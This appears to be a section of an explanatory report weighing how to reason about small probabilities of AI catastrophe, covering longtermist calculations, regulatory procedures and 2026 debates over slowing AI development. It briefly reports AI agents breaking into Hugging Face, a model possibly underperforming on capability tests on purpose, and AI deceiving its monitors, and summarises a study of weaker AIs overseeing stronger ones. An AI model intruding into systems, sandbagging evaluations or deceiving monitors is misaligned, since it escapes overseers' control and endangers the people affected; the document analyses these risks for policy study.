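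Masrani (2020), in *against longtermism*, criticises an earlier version of the calculation, which assumed a quadrillion future lives and estimated that a $10,000 gift to AI safety would save 100,000 of them. Masrani objects that numbers this easy to adjust could justify taking money away from any charity. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this objection. They calculate that if the risk were only 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it, then $100 would save 0.001 lives on the restricted estimate of future lives, and malaria nets would be better. They think it would be unreasonable to hold all three assumptions together.

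The estimate looks very different if only living people count. In its summary, the Global Priorities Institute asks whether it is fanatical to spend $1 billion on a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe when the money could almost certainly help many people now. At $4,000 a life, $1 billion spent on malaria nets would save 250,000 people. A 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 8 billion people would save 80,000 in expectation. On these figures, the case for AI safety over malaria nets depends on future generations.

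That result comes from the deliberately low 0.1%. If p is 5% and $1 billion still prevents 1% of catastrophes, the money saves 4 million living people in expectation, at $250 each. The forum post *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* uses an older estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would cut AI risk by 1%. Assuming 30 years of spending, an initial risk of 10% and a relative cut of 1%, saving a life costs $375. Nobody has measured the 1% in any of these calculations. If it should be 0.01%, each cost is a hundred times higher, which would make AI safety less cost-effective than malaria nets but still far cheaper than the $10 million that US agencies will spend to prevent a death.

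### Kosonen's three arguments

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) considers and rejects three arguments that ignoring small probabilities undermines longtermism.

According to the Low Risks Argument, existential catastrophes are too unlikely to count. Kosonen replies that even a 0.1% risk from AI is above any reasonable threshold for ignoring small probabilities. More surprisingly, she argues that extinction would probably count under tail discounting even if its probability were one in a billion. Tail discounting ignores a small probability at each end of the range of outcomes, from worst to best, and extinction is probably not at either end. There is a substantial chance that the future will contain so much suffering that extinction would be better, and a substantial chance that the future will be good, so extinction ranks somewhere in the middle.

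The Small Future Argument is that the future is too small to matter so much once we ignore unlikely scenarios such as space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen tests this with a donor who has $10,000 to give. Spending it on malaria nets would save 2.5 lives, so to do better, another cause has to add more than 2.5 future lives in expectation. She assumes a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years.

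| Cause | Chance that $10,000 prevents extinction or a similar catastrophe | Future lives needed to beat malaria nets | How long humanity must be expected to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

The AI row uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimate and excludes the benefit to anyone living in the next hundred years. An expected 265 years corresponds to an extinction risk of 0.38% a year, or about 31% per century. Nearly all of those expected years fall within the next 2,000 years, which humanity has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of surviving. The result therefore doesn't depend on a tiny chance of an immense future. It requires counting new lives as much as saved ones, which people with a person-affecting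 view reject.

The No Difference Argument is the critics' point about individual contributions. Kosonen divides the possibilities into three: a 0.1% chance that an AI catastrophe happens whatever a donor does, a 99.9% chance that none happens whatever she does, and a 1 in 10 billion chance that her gift determines whether one happens. If she ignores the last possibility, she must conclude that her gift achieves nothing and that she should buy malaria nets instead.

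One problem is that the result depends on how the donor divides the possibilities, just as the simple threshold rule's result depends on how outcomes are divided. But Kosonen's main reply is that the argument is self-defeating when many people follow it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and 100,000 launch sites each have an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it. If every site fires, the chance of success is over 99%. But a crew that applies Buffon's threshold ignores its own chance and doesn't fire, to save the small cost of a launch. If every crew does this, everyone dies. A theory that recommends this is implausible, so its supporters need to consider what everyone's acts can achieve together. Kosonen argues that the No Difference Argument then fails, because $1 billion from many donors has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe.

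That last step is less secure than it looks, because a chance of 1 in 100,000 is below Buffon's threshold, though just above Condorcet's 1 in 144,768. Someone who uses Buffon's threshold would have to consider a larger joint effort or assume an AI risk above 0.1%. With the 5% risk and the programme in the opening example, the joint chance is 1 in 200, which is above both thresholds.

### One act or everyone's acts

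Most people accept sacrifices that almost never make a difference, such as taking the time to vote. If one election result would be worth $1,000 more than the other to each of 300 million people, a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding it is worth $30,000 to the country. A voter who ignores small probabilities has to ignore that $30,000, even though the voters together certainly decide the result.

Seat belts raise the same question within a single life. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive at one in a million. If a belt removes a third of the risk, wearing it for one mile prevents a death with a probability of a little under one in a billion. Somebody who judged each mile separately could leave it off every time. Over 500,000 miles, the belt's benefit adds up to about 1 in 3,000, more than Buffon would ignore. (Greaves and MacAskill allow that this may not be why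 people wear seat belts on short trips.)

Considering everyone's acts together also helps to distinguish AI safety from the mugging. The chance that the mugger has magical powers is the same whether one person pays him or a billion do, because he either has them or doesn't. But a useful research programme is more likely to succeed if more people fund it. The grants are not fully independent, since they could all fail if alignment is impossible, but the programme's 1 in 200 figure already includes that possibility.

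A commenter on the forum post *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* asks why a person who cares only about consequences should care about this joint probability when she controls only her own gift. Kosonen offers several answers. One is that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. Another appeals to evidential decision theory, on which a person should choose the act that would be the best news. Her decision to give would be good news because it is evidence that people who think like her will give too. The commenter accepts neither answer as a full solution, and doubts that one person's choice is evidence about many others unless the universe contains a vast number of similar people.

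Kosonen also acknowledges that judging acts together makes a person's duty depend on how many others face the same choice, perhaps including aliens in distant galaxies. These problems are serious for a donor but matter much less for AI policy, because a government decides on the whole programme at once and can compare it with a 1 in 200 chance. Greaves and MacAskill similarly suggest that the probabilities may be troublingly small for an individual but not for a society.

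### When a policy might make things worse

The calculation must include the chance that a programme increases the risk as well as the chance that it helps. If one country makes its AI companies slow down, a rival may cut its own safety tests to overtake them. If the rules are strict, a company may move its work to a country where nobody inspects it. A ban on training larger models would also prevent safety researchers from studying how those models fail. Spending on research can backfire too, because a method that makes AI systems more obedient also makes them more profitable and could speed up their development. One reader of *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* thinks it is unclear whether past work on AI risk, apart from building up the field, has done more good than harm.

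Suppose the programme has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 0.5 percentage points and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is

0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.01 percentage points

which is a fiftieth of the original effect. The programme's net contribution falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000, and the grant's from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 100 million. If V is 1,000 world-years, the programme is now worth 0.1 world-years instead of 5. If the chance of helping drops from 51% to 49%, it is worth minus 0.1.

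If a policy does more harm than good in expectation, a larger future makes the expected loss larger. Raising V to a million world-years changes the expected value from minus 0.1 to minus 100. The calculation also assumes, for convenience, that the possible harm and benefit are equal in size. If the harm is twice as large, the programme lowers the expected risk only if its chance of helping is more than two-thirds.

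AI policy most resembles the mugging in this respect, but the resemblance is limited. Pascal's decision can depend on a difference between two probabilities that no evidence could detect. In contrast, people can study whether a licensing rule has a 40% or a 60% chance of backfiring, for example by checking whether companies have moved in response to earlier rules.

Such a study could be worth more than the programme itself. If it established for certain whether the programme would help, the government would go ahead only if the answer was yes, and the expected reduction would be 0.51 × 0.5, or about 0.26 percentage points. That is about 25 times the expected reduction from going ahead without the study. No real study could be so conclusive, but Greaves and MacAskill make the related argument that a society unsure how to help the far future can fund research into the question, or invest its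 money until a good opportunity appears.

### Cluelessness

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can make even a rough estimate of these effects. If you delay a stranger by a minute on a trip to the shops, you may change when he and his partner conceive a child, and so which child they have. Over the centuries, that child's descendants will affect millions of people. The trip's unforeseeable consequences are almost certainly far larger than its foreseeable ones. James Lenman argued in 2000 that this is a serious problem for anyone who judges acts by all their consequences.

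Greaves and MacAskill reply that such consequences cancel out in expectation. As far as you know, going out is no more likely to lead to a tyrant's birth than staying at home. An AI safety programme is different because it has an intended effect, and they think it too pessimistic to insist that it is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. Their argument is reasonable for a programme that tests models for dangerous behaviour, but harder to accept for a large intervention in competition between states, where the intended effect is only one of several foreseeable ones.

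Another worry is that we may have overlooked whatever matters most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. They could not have known how much science would matter, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a careful person can include "everything I haven't thought of" among the possibilities and still act reasonably on what she knows. But the violence would have done just as much harm even if the people who chose it had reasoned well.

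They also answer the objection that people who dislike unknown probabilities should prefer malaria nets, whose effects are well measured. Suppose you will receive $100 if a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls is red. Somebody offers you a second bet that pays $100 if the same ball is black. The second bet's chance of winning is unknown, but together the two bets guarantee you $100. Similarly, the risk from AI is already highly uncertain, and a safety programme with uncertain effects could leave the overall future no more uncertain than before.

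The hardest version of the objection to answer is that a reasonable person should consider a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and call one option better only if it does better throughout that range. Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable range would include an effect as small as 0.001 lives per $100, although they find this less clear than the claim that such a figure would be unreasonable as a single estimate. Their reply addresses whether a benefit might be too small, but for many policies the greater doubt is whether there is a benefit at all or a harm. If the programme's chance of helping could reasonably be anything from 45% to 60%, its expected effect ranges from raising the risk by 0.05 percentage points to lowering it by 0.1. On this view, neither funding the programme nor refusing to fund it is better, and a larger V doesn't change this because it increases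 both the possible expected harm and the possible expected benefit.

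## How do governments and developers decide about unlikely catastrophes?

Officials have long had to make decisions about reactors, airliners and pesticides, even though philosophers still haven't settled how to treat small probabilities. The procedures now in use or under discussion for AI are cost-benefit analysis, limits on probability, capability thresholds and precaution. Only the first two need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which is part of the appeal of the others.

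### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis is the closest that official practice comes to expected value reasoning. US agencies follow Circular A-4, which has no special procedure for catastrophes. If a rule has effects of more than $1 billion a year, the agency must formally analyse the uncertainties, using probabilities where it can. If it can't put a figure on an important benefit, it should calculate how large that benefit would have to be for the rule to break even. The Department of Homeland Security has done this for rules against terrorism. Because nobody can supply the probability of an attack, it calculated how many attacks a rule would need to prevent. Britain's Green Book, the Treasury's appraisal manual, calls the break-even figure a "switching value".

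Under Circular A-4, an agency facing large uncertainty should consider doing more research before it regulates, especially if the rule would force companies into investments they can't undo. It must also count the harm from waiting. This advice suits a rule that makes power stations install expensive filters. With advanced AI, the irreversible step may be the release of the system, and then the same reasoning favours regulating first. British guidance from 2008 has officials repeat the calculation without pure time preference when later generations face irreversible losses.

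No government seems to have published an appraisal of an AI rule that assigns a probability to catastrophe. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU's AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000. The assessment did not cover the rules for the most capable general-purpose models because legislators added them later. Circular A-4 does not bind Congress or the states, and federal AI legislation has largely stalled, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

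### Limits on probability

A probability limit sets the highest acceptable chance of an accident, whatever the benefits of the activity. For airliners, American and European regulators want any single failure that would cause a catastrophe to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Their reasoning began with the accident record:

1. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours.
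2. Failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours, and new designs should do no worse.
3. An airliner has perhaps 100 possible catastrophic failures (an admittedly arbitrary figure), so each gets a hundredth of the total.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also started from risks that people already accept. Under its 1986 policy, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. A related target allows one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

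Limits on the risk of global catastrophe have a shorter history. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of its destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a very advanced system. In December 2025 the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked companies for proof that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in 100 million. That limit is 10,000 times stricter than the American target for reactor core damage, although Russell described it as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. Losing control of AI could be far worse than core damage. If it killed everyone, a yearly risk at Russell's limit would still amount to 80 expected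 deaths a year among people now alive.

Proving that a system meets a risk limit is much harder than setting the limit. If a system runs for T years without an accident, its operator can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/T. Showing this way that a system meets Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year would take 300 million years without an accident. Aircraft engineers have the same problem, and they address it by multiplying the failure probabilities of independent parts. If two such parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

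The multiplication is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. Boeing classed a malfunction of the 737 MAX's automatic trim system as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds. Two crashes killed 346 people. The assumption that safeguards fail independently is especially doubtful for AI, since a system that can deceive one monitor may deceive the others in the same way.

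Tegmark and three colleagues tried to measure one part of the risk in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in four games, then modelled how often supervision would succeed if the gap in ability were as large as that between two chess players when the stronger is expected to score 91%. It succeeded about 52% of the time in the most favourable game and about 9% in the least. These results come from games, but the failure rates they imply, about 48% and 91%, are far higher than one in 100 million.

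### Capability thresholds

Most existing AI rules depend on what a system can do or how much computation went into training it. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which triggers its strictest duties for such models, if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test and secure the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. Developers can comply by following a code of practice, which calls for tiers of risk defined by capabilities. Estimates of probability are optional.

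California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, but its main duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law sets no probability threshold for "material". New York passed a similar law the same year.

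Developers' own frameworks also use thresholds. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company adds safeguards as its models reach specified thresholds, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, one sign of "critical" ability in AI research is that a model makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI now wants thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

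These rules are practical because someone can run a test and get an answer this month. They also depend on an unstated judgement about probability, because nobody would set a threshold without some idea of how dangerous a model beyond it would be. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends making that judgement openly. A company would first decide what level of risk is acceptable, use that level to choose the capability threshold, and then rely mainly on the threshold, since capabilities are easier to measure than risks.

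Even a well-chosen threshold does little if the safeguards it triggers are weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the required reports and audits would have "teeth", and complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another for its real decisions. A threshold can also miss a dangerous model that performs badly on the test, perhaps deliberately.

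### Precaution and the worst case

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Few people who do cost-benefit analysis would disagree with this modest principle. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do the dangerous thing. A 2025 public statement with over 50,000 signatories does this for AI. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely (reprinted in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have a bill that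 would outlaw superintelligence permanently.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions. Banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal, which kills people through air pollution and warms the climate. Strict testing protects some patients from harmful drugs, but others die waiting for good ones. Sunstein argued that the principle seems clear only because people look at one risk and overlook the others.

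Defenders have answered by restricting the principle. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires consistency, so that nobody may use a standard of evidence to ban an activity if the same standard would also ban the precaution. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would apply it only where the maximin rule makes sense. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is hopeless. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that it would have a New Yorker turn down a much better job in Chicago because the plane might crash. Gardiner, following John Rawls, accepts it if three conditions hold, and if the threats are realistic:

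- people have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept.

Advanced AI arguably meets the first condition and clearly meets the third. The second is doubtful because, if Bostrom's argument for a fairly early launch is right, most people alive today have a great deal to gain from superintelligence. Sunstein has since come to accept maximin for some catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that avoiding them doesn't cost too much or create equally bad dangers.

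### One delay, judged four ways

The example policy used throughout is a one-year delay in launching an advanced AI system. Suppose that launching now carries a 1% risk of extinction, spread evenly over the next ten years, and that waiting would cut the risk to 0.9%. The delay would lose 0.1 world-years, mostly because new medicines would arrive later.

| Procedure | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
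| Cost-benefit analysis, discount rate of 3% | Launch now (benefit 0.033, cost 0.1) | Value of the future |
| Cost-benefit analysis, discount rate of 0.1% | Wait (benefit 1, cost 0.1) | Value of the future |
| Limit of one in 100 million a year | Launch neither now nor in a year | Level of risk |
| Capability threshold | Wait only if the system is over the threshold without the required safeguards | Test results |
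| Maximin, if never launching is safe | Never launch | Which disasters count as possible |

Under the probability limit, neither the cost of the delay nor the size of the improvement matters. The yearly risk of 0.1% is 100,000 times the limit, and 0.09% is still 90,000 times the limit. If every further year of work removed a tenth of the remaining risk, the launch would have to wait about 110 years. Britain's safety regulator uses a much looser limit for industrial hazards, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for any member of the public. Meeting that limit would still take 22 years.

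The capability threshold doesn't depend on the 1% estimate either. If the system passes its tests, the company can launch at once, even if the risk really is 1%. If it fails, the company has to wait until the safeguards are ready, whether that takes a month or ten years.

Maximin barely distinguishes between the two launch dates, because extinction is the worst outcome of both. It favours waiting only because everyone would get one more year before extinction, and a year later it would favour waiting again for the same reason. If never launching is also dangerous, because a rival might build a worse system, extinction is the worst outcome of every option and the rule gives almost no guidance, which illustrates Sunstein's objection.

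### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), because society may need "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). They wanted an international effort, partly because companies are in a prisoner's dilemma (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Each may prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors.

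The signatories did not have to agree on a probability or a limit, because the option to slow down can be worth having even for someone who thinks a slowdown now would be a mistake. Suppose the 1% risk in the example is really a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, with a 10% risk of extinction, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. Waiting a year in either case loses 0.1 world-years. If researchers could find out before the launch whether the system is dangerous, people would need to wait only one time in ten. The expected loss would fall to 0.01 world-years, with the same reduction in risk. At a 3% discount rate, that reduction is worth 0.033 world-years, so the delay is now easily worthwhile.

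The argument holds only if the warning comes in time, people believe it, and the tools exist beforehand, which is what the letter asked for. In the example, the tools are worth building if the resources required are worth less than 0.023 world-years.

### Amodei's two essays

In September, Dario Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face agents could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk".

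Amodei is reasoning about expected loss without using numbers. He describes a large loss, says that time would make it less likely, and thinks a delay is acceptable because progress would still be fast. A year earlier, he had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. If that meant extinction, and a one-year delay removed a tenth of the risk, the delay would save people now alive one world-year in expectation, ten times what they would lose from it in the example. His conclusion therefore holds without counting future generations, provided the extra time is useful. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

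In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how people build it, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He is right that we should judge a policy by how much it changes that probability. But somebody still has to decide when the remaining risk is low enough, and "very small" could mean one in 100 or one in 100 million. Thezvi complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that people can build AI safely, and never explains how he would find out if he were wrong.

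Amodei's legislative proposals are mostly capability thresholds. Under them, authorities could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait and has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

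OpenAI published its own statement the same day. According to Free Press Journal, the company would give up superintelligence entirely if the alternative were a system that ended human control. This position ranks two outcomes but sets no limit on the acceptable chance of losing control, and any developer who builds superintelligence has to accept some chance.

### Why the US government refused

President Trump rejected the September call within days. He said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*) and that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The first remark is a claim that p is close to zero. If p were below 0.1% and a year's delay still removed only a tenth of it, the delay would fail the expected value test even with the future valued at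 1,000 world-years.

The second remark concerns the cost of losing a race, and a version of it applies even if p is high. Suppose a one-year American delay lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9%, but a Chinese developer may overtake and launch a system with a 3% risk. If the chance of that is 5%, the overall risk becomes

0.95 × 0.9% + 0.05 × 3% = 1.005%

so the delay has made extinction slightly more likely. Trump has not made this calculation, and he speaks of American leadership more than of survival. But it identifies the figure that he and Amodei would need to argue about, since Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Amodei thinks that tighter controls on chip exports would protect the American lead and leave room for caution. If they lowered the chance of being overtaken to 1%, the overall risk with the delay would be 0.92%.

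Other opponents of a slowdown dispute how much harm it would do. Townhall's opinion article *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) proposes that developers devote at least 75% of their computing power to serving users and researchers, and less to making AI improve itself. It presents this as an alternative to pacing, but the proposal would also slow self-improvement. If existing systems can find many of the cures, the loss from waiting for more powerful ones is less than 0.1 world-years.

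The government has given the danger some attention. In September it brokered the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which leading companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. In a November speech quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*, Trump called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that need careful management, and again opposed any "robust regulation".

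Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may try to legislate anyway. If a new law left the details to a federal agency, the agency would normally have to assess its rules under Circular A-4. Its economists would have to either estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe or calculate how high that probability must be for the rules to break even.
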